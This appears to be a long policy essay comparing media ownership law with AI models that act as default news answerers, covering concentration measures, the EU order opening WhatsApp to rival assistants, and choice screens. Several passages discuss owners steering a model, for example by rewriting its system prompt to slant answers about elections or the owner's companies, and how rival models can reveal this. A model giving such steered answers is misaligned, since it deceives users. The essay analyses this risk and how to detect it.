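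## What does media ownership law say about concentrated power over opinion?

A WhatsApp user who can't tell whether Meta AI's answers have changed is in much the same position as a reader in a town with one newspaper. Democracies have used media ownership laws to deal with the one-newspaper problem for decades. Most of these laws limit how much of the media one owner can control, in the hope that rival owners will expose one another. They don't try to judge whether a newspaper or broadcaster is fair. Their aim is media plurality, which means that people can draw on several independent sources and no owner has too much influence on opinion.

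### The case for many owners

The US Supreme Court set out much of the reasoning in two cases. In the early 1940s, more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press, a cooperative that gathered and shared news. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to non-members and made it hard for members' local competitors to join. The government sued under antitrust law, and the cooperative argued that the First Amendment's protection of the press shielded it. The Court rejected that argument in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the amendment assumes the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that a newspaper's freedom to publish does not include a freedom to join with others to keep rivals from publishing.

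The Associated Press had shut rivals out, but in *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court let regulators act before an owner had done anything wrong. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had barred anyone from newly combining a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. Although the evidence that such combinations harmed the news was inconclusive, the Court upheld the rule because the FCC could reasonably expect two outlets with one owner to differ less than two rivals would. The Court also relied on the shortage of broadcast frequencies, which forced the government to choose among applicants. This second reason wouldn't apply to AI models, because they don't compete for frequencies.

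The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker gave one of the fullest defences of ownership limits in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007). He argued that a democracy should spread the power to shape opinion widely, for much the same reason that it gives each citizen one vote. On this view, concentrated ownership is a problem even if the owners behave well, and even if more owners would have published the same stories. A good owner may leave the power unused, but the next owner could use it, or the same owner could in a crisis. Baker pointed to Silvio Berlusconi, whose television channels helped him become prime minister of Italy. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, also describes concentrated power over opinion as "a menace in itself".

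Dividing control among owners involves the same trade-off as dividing computers between two systems. Suppose any owner has a 5% chance of misusing an outlet in a given year. With ten equal-sized owners who act independently, the chance of at least one abuse is 40%, but the chance that most of them misuse their outlets is only about three in a million. The benefit shrinks if one government or a few large advertisers can put pressure on all ten.

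Baker's argument applies with little change to an AI model that answers for a whole platform. The model's current owner may be careful, but a new owner could rewrite its system prompt in minutes.

### Do owners change the news?

Ownership limits can reduce news coverage, because a large company can often pay for reporting that several small ones could not. The limits are harder to justify if owners have little effect on what their outlets publish, and the evidence on how much effect they have is mixed.

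In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the political phrases in more than 400 American newspapers with those that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress. A newspaper that wrote "death tax" instead of "estate tax", for example, sounded more Republican. The newspapers' slant closely followed the politics of their local readers. After accounting for where the newspapers were sold, the economists found little sign that those with the same owner were more alike in slant than those with different owners.

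*Local News and National Politics* (Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, 2019) found that a change of owner clearly affected what local television stations covered. It followed stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a company known for its conservative commentary, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same areas, these stations gave more time to national politics and less to local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. The stations Sinclair bought lost only a small share of their viewers.

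Both results can be right, because most newspaper owners may give readers what they want while a few with strong views do not. An average over hundreds of newspapers could easily miss those few, and a measure of overall slant could miss an owner who interferes only with stories about their own business.

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the concentration of news ownership in 55 countries with how much influence journalists said owners had on their work. Journalists tended to report more influence where ownership was more concentrated (a correlation of 0.32), and the link remained after adjusting for national income, internet use and population. But countries with concentrated ownership may differ in other ways, such as press freedom, so concentration may not have caused the influence.

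The newspaper study is less reassuring about AI models than about newspapers. Readers who dislike a paper's slant can stop buying it, and journalists can resist an owner's orders or leak them. Someone who gets an occasional answer from a built-in model has less reason to look for another model. A few employees can also change a model's answers without having to persuade a newsroom.

### Ownership rules in late 2026

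The United States is loosening its limits on media ownership. For over 20 years, the FCC has barred any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's television households. The cap counts every household that could watch a station, whether or not it does. In August 2026, the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap (Law360, *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*). The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026). The FCC will then review large deals one by one for their effects on local service, competition and the diversity of viewpoints. It took the same approach in 2017 to combinations of newspapers and broadcasters it had once banned.

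Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) reports that critics say the FCC lacks the authority to lift the cap. The FCC replies that Congress told it to "modify its rules" when Congress set the cap, and that the power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again later.

Britain keeps a fixed limit on the stakes large newspaper groups can hold in the main commercial television licences, but judges most media deals individually. The culture secretary can issue a public interest intervention notice, which requires the competition regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to investigate. The culture secretary can then block the deal or attach conditions. The grounds for intervening include the need for accurate news, a sufficient range of views and enough different people in control of the media that serve each audience, according to the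 UK government's *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime*. In February 2026 the culture secretary issued a notice about a bid for the Telegraph newspapers by DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail. She asked both regulators to report by 10 June, according to her statement on Parallel Parliament (2026).

German law depends more on audience size. Its media treaty presumes that a television company has too much power over opinion if its channels average 30% of the national audience over a year, or 25% if it is also strong in related media markets. The company then can't expand in television, and it may have to give up holdings or provide airtime to independent producers. The rule applies even if the company reached the threshold by making popular programmes, without buying rivals.

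A German commission called the KEK applies this test and has also tried to count influence from other media. In 2006 it blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, based partly on converting the influence of Springer's newspapers into an equivalent share of television viewing. German courts later ruled that the KEK had gone too far. When the Italian group MFE took over ProSiebenSat.1 in 2025, the KEK found the deal harmless because it did not strengthen the broadcaster's existing influence, CMPF reports. Germany is now overhauling its media concentration law.

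The European Media Freedom Act is meant to give all EU countries a common approach. Since 8 August 2025, its Article 22 has required each country to have rules for assessing how a media merger would affect plurality and editorial independence, separately from its effects on competition. In 2025, only four countries had a separate procedure for media mergers in general, and 16 judged them on economic grounds alone. The countries that have since passed new laws have mostly copied the article's wording without explaining how to apply it, and the European Commission has been slow to issue the guidelines that would help them do so.

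The European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, adopted its first opinion on a merger under the act on 9 April 2026. The opinion concerned the Swiss company Ringier's sale of its Hungarian business to Indamedia, a group widely regarded as close to the government. Hungary had not assessed the deal's effects on plurality. The Board concluded that the sale put plurality and editorial independence at risk, citing the merged company's reach, its ownership and the wider concentration of Hungarian media.

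The Board was more cautious about Belgium, where a merger gave the Rossel group full or partial control of every French-language printed daily. It expressed concern but declined to give a formal opinion, because it considered the case "essentially national in nature". Belgium's competition authority approved the merger with light conditions. A merger involving a default answerer that serves the whole EU would probably pass the cross-border test more easily than the Rossel merger.

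### Measuring concentration

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Suppose that four owners have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's news audience. The HHI is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.3. If the two smallest owners merge, the HHI rises to 3,400 and the equivalent number of owners falls to 2.9.

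Carragher and Carley calculated the HHI for 77 countries, using the traffic of 9,761 websites, most of which publish news. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 1,715, about the score of a market with six equal owners. Britain scored 1,877, of which the BBC's 40% share accounts for 1,600. Türkiye scored only 1,360, although many of its largest media groups have close ties to the government. A low HHI therefore doesn't guarantee that owners are independent, and a high one may reflect a public broadcaster that is legally required to be impartial.

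The HHI also can't measure how far outlets share mistakes, but the effective number of sources does. If ten separately owned outlets of equal size all rewrite the same news agency's report, the HHI is 1,000, but together they provide hardly more information than one outlet.

### AI models cite a narrower set of outlets than people visit

So far, AI models seem to concentrate attention, though they could introduce people to outlets they would never have visited. Carragher and Carley used data from Ahrefs, a company that counts how often AI systems cite each website when they answer common questions from Google searches. They calculated the HHI of the news citations in each country and divided it by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. A ratio of 2 would mean that citations were twice as concentrated as visits. The table shows the median ratio across countries.

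| AI system | Citations compared with traffic, by outlet | Citations compared with traffic, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The systems also tended to cite similar outlets. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by how often each system cited them, and the median correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65. If the systems shared only a tendency to cite popular websites, the median would have been about 0.26.

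Carragher and Carley acknowledge that part of the gap between citations and traffic may be unavoidable, because an AI answer cites only a few sources. Small samples also exaggerate concentration. If a model is equally likely to cite any of ten outlets, the true HHI is 1,000, but 50 independent citations will give an average HHI of 1,180 by chance. This could inflate the figures for countries with few recorded citations. The Ahrefs questions also lean towards English and the United States. A smaller set of questions from real users gave similar results by outlet, though with wide margins of error.

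When real users asked questions in their country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. An ownership rule written for domestic broadcasters does not prevent this, because an American company's model can give a foreign government's outlets an audience without any change of ownership.

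British evidence also suggests that AI answers rely on few outlets. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 100 news questions. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) reports that the most-cited outlet accounted for 34% of the journalistic sources in the answers. That share alone adds 1,156 points to an HHI.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, Nielsen used IPPR's counts for the top ten news brands to calculate an HHI for each of the four systems, then compared the results with figures that he and Richard Fletcher had calculated for Britain in 2017. All four systems were far more concentrated than news that people reached through search engines, social media, news aggregators or direct visits to websites. He warns that the two sets of figures are not directly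 comparable, because most of the 2017 data came from tracking what people read, whereas the AI data came from prompts that researchers wrote. The gap might differ if both sets came from the same year and the same people.

### Comparing AI Overviews with a merger

On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery in a deal worth over $110 billion, which brought CBS News and CNN under one owner. Twelve state attorneys general had challenged the deal. Carragher and Carley estimate that it raises the American HHI for online news by 9.9%. They also consider a scenario in which all the traffic news sites get from ordinary search results passes through Google's AI Overviews, and visitors spread across outlets in proportion to the overviews' citations. In that scenario, the American HHI would rise by 33.3%, about 3.4 times as much as from the merger. The median country's HHI would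 rise by 26.3%.

These figures describe an extreme case, not a forecast. The calculation assumes that AI Overviews have almost no effect on news traffic today and then assigns them all search traffic. It also assumes that readers follow the citations, although Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click only about one in 20. If most readers stop at the summary, even the outlets that Google cites most may lose visitors. Carragher and Carley say that only data collected over time could show whether traffic follows citations.

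A merger also gives one owner control over competing outlets. Paramount's owners can now hire, dismiss and set policy at both CBS News and CNN. An outlet that AI Overviews cites often may gain readers, but it gains no control over its rivals. Google has that control because it decides how the model picks and summarises its sources, yet an HHI of cited outlets doesn't include Google.

### Many sources can still mean one model

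The sources that models cite can be more or less concentrated than the models themselves. If everyone in a country uses one model that cites 100 outlets equally often, the HHI is 100 for sources but 10,000 for models, because a single company decides how to present all 100 outlets' reporting. If the country instead has five equally popular models that all cite the same two outlets equally often, the HHI is 5,000 for sources and 2,000 for models.

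The country with one model is more exposed to capture, while the country whose five models depend on two outlets is more exposed to shared mistakes, since an error by either outlet can reach the users of all five. Requiring a model to cite more outlets would help with shared mistakes, but it wouldn't stop an owner from adding an instruction about one company or politician.

Nobody publishes a good measure of how concentrated news use is among AI models, and companies' monthly user totals don't provide one. Even survey estimates of how many people use AI for news differ. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) gives a much higher figure than the 4% weekly use that the Reuters Institute found in Britain, so the results depend a lot on how the question is asked.

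Even with better data, the usual thresholds might not reveal a problem. British adults see about 12 news sources a month on average, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. Suppose that one company's model serves 60% of the adults who use AI for news, and that each of them gives it as much attention as each of their 11 other sources. If one fifth of adults use AI for news, as Ofcom's figure indicates, the model would reach 12% of adults and receive about 1% of the country's attention to news, far below Germany's 30% threshold.

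That low share is partly reassuring, but an annual average would hide the surge in questions at the start of a war. To catch this, a regulator would have to measure reliance during particular events, which none of the existing thresholds do.

### Why a default answerer mostly escapes

| Rule | When it applies | Who it covers | Does it reach a built-in AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC review of television ownership | A company buys stations | Broadcasters | No |
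| UK public interest test | A merger | Newspapers, online news publications and broadcasters | Only if the model's owner merges with one of these |
| German audience-share test | A company's audience passes a threshold | Television companies | No |
| Article 22 | A merger | Media companies and platforms that give access to media | Possibly, in a merger |

Most of these rules apply only when companies merge. Google and Meta developed their models themselves and added them to services people already used, so there was no deal for a media regulator to examine. CMPF points out that Article 22 doesn't cover a company that gains power by growing, or one that had too much power before the article applied.

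The deals in Grok's history did not fit these rules because of their timing or ownership. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, before Grok existed, so regulators could not have considered what the model might do there. SpaceX bought xAI, which by then included X, after Article 22 had begun to apply. Article 22 covers platforms that give people access to media content, which might include X, but merger law generally requires a change of control, and Musk controlled the companies on both sides.

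The British government extended its public interest test from printed newspapers to online news publications, but deliberately left out online intermediaries. The test covers an online publication only if its publisher has "editorial control", meaning responsibility for the content, its presentation and the decision to publish it first. The government reasoned that social networks and aggregators such as Google News don't qualify because they republish other people's work.

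That reasoning fits a list of headlines better than an AI answer, because Google's model writes the text of an AI Overview and Google decides how to present it. The wording may also not have appeared anywhere before. Google could still argue that AI Overviews fall outside the definition because news is only an incidental part of what they cover. Even if the definition did include them, the test would apply only if Google took part in a merger.

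In *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee called the decision to leave technology companies out of the rules "oddly short sighted", arguing that they increasingly act as publishers when they produce news summaries. The government had worried about burdening large numbers of businesses, but the committee thought the government could easily limit the rules to the largest intermediaries. It recommended that the government and Ofcom set a timetable for including them.

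Ofcom has recognised for years that online intermediaries pose a risk to plurality, but it has not proposed bringing them into the merger test. It named them as one of three risks to plurality that existing rules don't cover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom outlines next steps in its work on the future of media*. Ofcom's 2021 recommendations covered companies that create news and left intermediaries for a possible later review. Its *Review of the Media Ownership Rules 2024* (2024) repeated those recommendations and added no new ones.

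Ofcom's discussion paper *The Era of Answer Engines* (November 2025) covers topics including how AI chatbots and search summaries work, how people use them and what they might mean for public service media. The paper isn't formal guidance and doesn't require companies to do anything. It also takes no position on whether any particular AI tool counts as a search service under Britain's Online Safety Act. That act concerns illegal and harmful content, so even a regulated AI model could lean towards one political party without breaking it.

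Some newer laws apply without a merger. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to assess risks to media freedom and pluralism before it launches new features, and a coalition of media organisations and campaign groups has complained to the German regulator about AI Overviews on that basis. This duty suits the problem better than a merger test does, because it applies when a company adds a model to an existing service. But a duty to assess and reduce risks is much vaguer than a limit on audience share, and Google makes the first assessment itself.

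Competition law can also apply to a company that has grown without mergers. In early 2026 Britain's competition regulator was consulting on rules to make Google rank publishers fairly in AI Overviews and credit them properly, while the European Commission was investigating Google's use of publishers' work. Competition authorities have acted on Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp. These cases could help publishers and rival developers, but they concern fair dealing between businesses, and a company whose AI model answers for a whole platform could treat every publisher fairly and still give users slanted answers.

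Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Between the cracks* that the EU's laws have a deeper gap. Media rules try to disperse "opinion power", the ability to influence how people form their views, but they mostly measure it through ownership and audiences. News organisations increasingly depend on large technology companies for their tools and readers. A newspaper that gets much of its income and traffic from an AI company may hesitate to investigate that company, yet an ownership register would count the two as independent because they have different owners.

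### The free speech obstacle in the United States

The First Amendment would probably stop American lawmakers from requiring a dominant model to give balanced answers. A Florida law once gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. The Miami Herald refused to print replies from Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, and he sued. His side argued that newspaper ownership had become so concentrated that ordinary people could no longer answer back. The Supreme Court took that argument seriously in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) but unanimously struck down the law, because it let the government override editors' decisions about what to print.

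The Court extended similar reasoning to social networks in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It didn't decide whether the laws were valid, and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that platforms that choose and arrange posts according to their own standards are "making expressive choices", which the First Amendment protects. It also said that a state's wish for a better balance of views does not justify interfering with those choices.

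An AI developer could make the same free-speech argument about its model. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that if content moderation is a form of expression, a company's decision to block certain kinds of chatbot answer arguably is too. If courts agree, the protection could be strongest where capture is most obvious. An owner who tells a model to distrust the mainstream media is expressing a view, and so has a stronger claim to protection than a company whose model leans one way by accident.

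The law is not settled, however. Brown notes that conduct traditionally counts as expression only if it is meant to convey a message that its audience would recognise, and users may not recognise a message in every restriction on a chatbot. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about posts to an AI model.

American courts also recognise users' right to receive information. Some scholars use this right to argue against regulating chatbots, since a rule about what models may discuss could keep people from ideas they want to hear. Brown describes another interpretation, in which citizens' need to be well informed gives governments a duty to support good information, perhaps even by requiring a chatbot to present contrasting answers. *Tornillo* makes that interpretation hard to use against a private company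 in the United States. European governments could apply it more easily, because many already require broadcasters to be impartial.

The 1945 Associated Press case leaves American lawmakers a more promising route. The Court stopped the cooperative from using its membership rules to keep competitors out, without telling it what to report. A law that prevented a platform from shutting out rival models could work similarly, since each developer would still decide how its own model answers. The platform might argue that choosing which models to offer is also expressive, a question courts have not yet had to decide.

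## Would letting rival models onto the platform help?

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants. Rivals have begun to return, but Meta AI still comes with the app, so the order may change little for people who never look for another assistant.

### How WhatsApp closed and reopened

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to send flight updates, for example, and until early 2026 an AI company could use it to offer an assistant that people messaged like any other contact. OpenAI said over 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

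On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to shut out companies whose main service on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant, though an airline, for example, could still use AI to answer its customers. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026 and removed ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, leaving Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp.

The Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 4 December 2025 after several small AI companies complained. The law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* describes what followed. On 9 February the Commission warned Meta that it might order access for rivals during the investigation. Meta let rivals back in for a fee on 4 March, and on 15 April the Commission objected that the fee had much the same effect as the ban. In May, Meta offered one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp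 to Rival AI Chatbots*.

In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. A per-message fee is especially hard on assistants because people exchange so many messages with them. At five cents a message, for example, a user who got 20 replies a day would cost the provider €30 a month. The company behind the assistant Poke told Ferrari and Crofts (2026), in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*, that it was open to "reasonable" charges but preferred to pay per user.

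The June order requires Meta to offer rivals the terms that applied before October 2025. It lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

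The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same interface. The complaint is somewhat persuasive when the order benefits OpenAI, which can afford to pay, but less so when it benefits a start-up. Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta* reports that Meta also argues WhatsApp isn't a key route to AI assistants, because people can find them in app stores, on websites and on their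 devices.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the court agrees. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, in 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

Rivals have returned. Poke announced its return two days after the order, and ChatGPT has been back since 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. But OpenAI restored it only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

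Two national authorities acted earlier. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp when the new terms came out. It widened the case to cover the terms, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes, and in December 2025 ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026.

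### An order about competition, not knowledge

The Commission's order concerns competition, not whether WhatsApp's users are well informed. To issue it, the Commission had to find that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position and that competition could suffer serious and irreparable damage before the investigation ended. Ribera spoke of Europe's 6,700 AI start-ups and of a market that might "tip" permanently to one company. She also mentioned users' choice of assistant, but not the accuracy of what the assistants tell them.

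Meta could therefore obey the order in full while slanting Meta AI's answers about an election. An assistant that repeats rumours has the same right of access as one that corrects them. The advantage is that officials can open a platform to rivals without deciding whose answers are true. A government that made access depend on accuracy would gain a new way to pressure companies over their models' answers.

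But competition law may stop protecting rivals' access to WhatsApp while the public still has a use for it. In the main case, the Commission will have to meet a higher standard of proof, and Steptoe expects much to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. If ChatGPT is thriving through its own app, Meta could win on that point. Even then, Meta AI would still be the easiest assistant to reach for someone who receives a doubtful message on WhatsApp. Media merger rules don't fill this gap, since Meta AI involved no merger.

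### Other ways to offer more than one model

The Commission is also creating access rights on phones. On 16 July 2026 it told Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android that its own services have, under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The decision covers 11 features of Android, and Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also describes a second decision, which requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Better search could help rivals find evidence that they now miss, though learning from Google's data might also make their results more like Google's.

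Access rights let users reach a rival but leave the platform's own model as the default. Meta AI appears at several points inside WhatsApp, while a user who wants ChatGPT has to message a particular phone number. Before the ban, 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, less than 2% of the app's 3 billion users.

A choice screen goes further by prompting people to pick a provider from a list, usually when they set up a device. The Digital Markets Act requires choice screens for some search engines and browsers, and its wording also covers virtual assistants. In early 2026, Britain's competition regulator proposed choice screens for search on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. On WhatsApp, a choice screen might let users choose which company's model answers when they press the AI button.

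Middleware adds an outside service between the platform and the user. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed letting people choose independent companies to filter and label what they see on social networks. For AI answers, a fact-checking charity might compare Grok's replies with published checks and warn users when they conflict. The charity would need data from the platform and a way to cover its costs. In private chats, it would also have to see what people were asking.

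Some supporters of plural provision want governments to fund models. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for publicly funded AI that doesn't answer to shareholders. Switzerland has already produced such a model, Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Anyone can download it and inspect how its developers trained it. Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so making it a platform's default would probably mean more wrong answers. It could be more useful as a second opinion or as a reference for people who test other models. It would need protection from interference by ministers, as a public broadcaster does.

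Verhulst (2023), in *Steering Responsible AI*, makes the general case for such arrangements, which he calls algorithmic pluralism. He argues that no AI system is neutral, because people with their own views choose its data and design. He thinks it is useful to require companies to disclose how a system works, but that people should also be able to choose between systems with different biases. His main example is the social network Bluesky, where users can switch between feeds built by outside developers, including feeds for technology news, baseball and Ukraine fundraising.

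Verhulst acknowledges several risks. Users may not want a choice, may not understand the options, or may pick whatever matches their existing views. Platforms might do less to remove harmful material once they can say that users chose their own filters. The largest companies might also find the technical requirements easiest to meet, so the policy could strengthen the firms it was meant to weaken. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but there is good evidence from web search for the first.

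### What happens when people can choose

Offering a choice often changes little. After the European Commission's 2018 ruling against Google over Android, new Android phones in Europe began asking users to choose a search engine. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that the European measures reduced Google's share of searches by less than one percentage point, while a similar measure in Russia reduced it by more than ten. Russia had Yandex, a strong local search engine that many people already knew, whereas most of the alternatives shown to Europeans were unfamiliar.

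In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues used a randomized field experiment with people who searched the web on computers to separate several possible reasons for staying with Google. Some Google users simply had to choose a search engine. This raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points, so most people were not staying with Google because of the trouble of changing a setting.

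The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks. Participants' opinion of Bing improved afterwards, and 33% of those who had accepted the payment preferred to keep using it. For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many people never changed it back. In the researchers' model, correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the other obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

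Court evidence also shows how much a default can matter. In the American government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default, compared with about 6% of American searches overall. People who stay with Edge may like Microsoft's products more than most, which could explain part of the difference.

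These results suggest that a default works mainly because people don't think about it and haven't tried the alternatives. A choice screen makes people think briefly about the choice but doesn't give them experience of a rival. Choice screens could do more for AI models than they did for search engines, because many people already use ChatGPT outside WhatsApp. That would make ChatGPT more like Yandex in Russia than Bing in Europe. On X, where Grok is a large part of how people argue, a rival might find it harder to attract users.

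We can use the HHI to measure how much these shifts would diversify a platform where everybody uses the same model. If 1% of users move to a rival, the HHI falls from 10,000 to 9,802, equivalent to 1.02 equal-sized providers. If 15% move, it falls to 7,450, equivalent to about 1.3.

A platform could spread its users much more evenly across rival models by assigning each user a default at random. Most people would probably keep the model they received, as many did in the Bing experiment. Random assignment would also stop people from sorting themselves by politics. But unless the rivals were about equally good, the platform would be deliberately giving some users a less accurate model. Platforms also have little reason to do this voluntarily.

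### Rivals can share the same mistakes

Splitting users evenly between models helps less than it seems, because the models' errors overlap. In the earlier example, two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and both wrong on 4.6%. If half the users rely on each model, everyone is misled on 4.6 claims in 100, compared with 10 when all users rely on one model. On another 10.8 claims, only one model is wrong and half the users are misled, so the average number of mistakes per user is still 10.

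This is a gain if harm comes only when nearly everyone is wrong at once, as in the bank run example. The gain disappears if hardly anybody uses the rival. With 99% of users on the default model, the rival's correct answers on the other 5.4 claims reach only 1% of them.

Users can gain more by asking both models, but they then have to decide what to do when the answers conflict. In this example, the models disagree on 10.8% of claims, and the default is right in half of those cases. A disagreement therefore doesn't show users which answer to believe, but it does give them a good reason to look for better evidence.

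The number of assistants on a platform can also overstate the variety of models behind them. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and many small assistants run on models rented from a large developer. WhatsApp could list ten assistants that depend on only three models. Under an access rule that counts brands, these would be ten choices, although one faulty update at a major developer could affect several of them.

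### Several partisan errors instead of one shared error

The objection that users won't switch models partly conflicts with the fear that they will split into political camps. If nearly everyone keeps the default, plural provision can't fragment the public much. Fragmentation becomes a risk when people care enough to choose, and politics may be one of the few things that makes them care. Republicans and Democrats on X already differ in whether they ask Grok or Perplexity, and most participants in experiments by He and colleagues picked the checker closer to their own politics.

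Suppose one neutral model misleads every user on 10 of 100 political claims. The platform replaces it with two partisan models, and half of the users choose each. Each model is wrong on 15 of the claims, but they are both wrong on only three.

| Over 100 political claims | One neutral model | Two partisan models |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per user | 10 | 15 |
| Claims on which everyone is wrong | 10 | 3 |
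| Claims on which the two halves disagree | 0 | 24 |

Whether opposing partisan errors are worse than a smaller shared one depends on the claims. If the mistakes are about the cost of a new tax, the two camps' errors might roughly cancel out in a vote. If they are about who won the last election, a public divided in half could be more dangerous than one that shares a smaller mistake. With partisan models, someone on the other side still has the right answer, but people may dismiss a correction because of its source.

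*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) makes a similar argument about countries. In the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, Asmolov writes, each side already has its own fact-checkers, whose work helps people dismiss what the other side says. Russia's state-backed War on Fakes project and Global Fact-Checking Network borrow the methods and language of independent fact-checking to defend official accounts. Asmolov expects national AI models to extend this one-sided fact-checking. Russia, China and other BRICS members have called for "sovereign" models to counter Western dominance, and the Russian government has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

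Journalists have already found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics, while Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics. So two models from different countries can have the same gap because their governments are friendly. Asmolov fears "epistemic fragmentation", in which rival checking systems give incompatible accounts and people lose any common set of facts. He thinks democracies that build national models run some of the same risk.

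Asmolov's article is a commentary, and he acknowledges that the evidence is partial. For example, the head of a Russian news agency has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof of a working system. He would rather have AI separate verified facts from contested interpretations and show how different sides see an event, though he says the potential of this approach is largely untested.

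National models also differ from plural provision because they can leave each user with little choice. If five equally large countries each allow only their own model, the HHI is 2,000 across all five but 10,000, the maximum, within each country. A Russian user who loses access to ChatGPT and Claude has fewer ways to check GigaChat, whose owner, Sberbank, is mostly state-owned. Asmolov's evidence therefore counts most strongly against closed national systems, and much less against letting several independent models compete on one platform.

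### Why rivals help more against capture

Ordinary mistakes often have causes that affect several models, but when an owner steers a model, the cause is usually inside one company. Rewriting Grok's system prompt doesn't change ChatGPT, so a rival model is more likely to expose a steered answer than an ordinary mistake.

In the example with two models that are each wrong on 10% of claims, the rival is right on only 54% of the default model's ordinary mistakes. Now suppose that the default model's owner makes it give false answers about the owner's other companies. If the rival is as accurate on that subject as on any other, it will be right 90% of the time. A tester who asks both models 20 questions about those companies should see them disagree on about 18, compared with about two out of 20 ordinary questions. The contrast would reveal the steering even if the tester didn't know at first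 which model was right.

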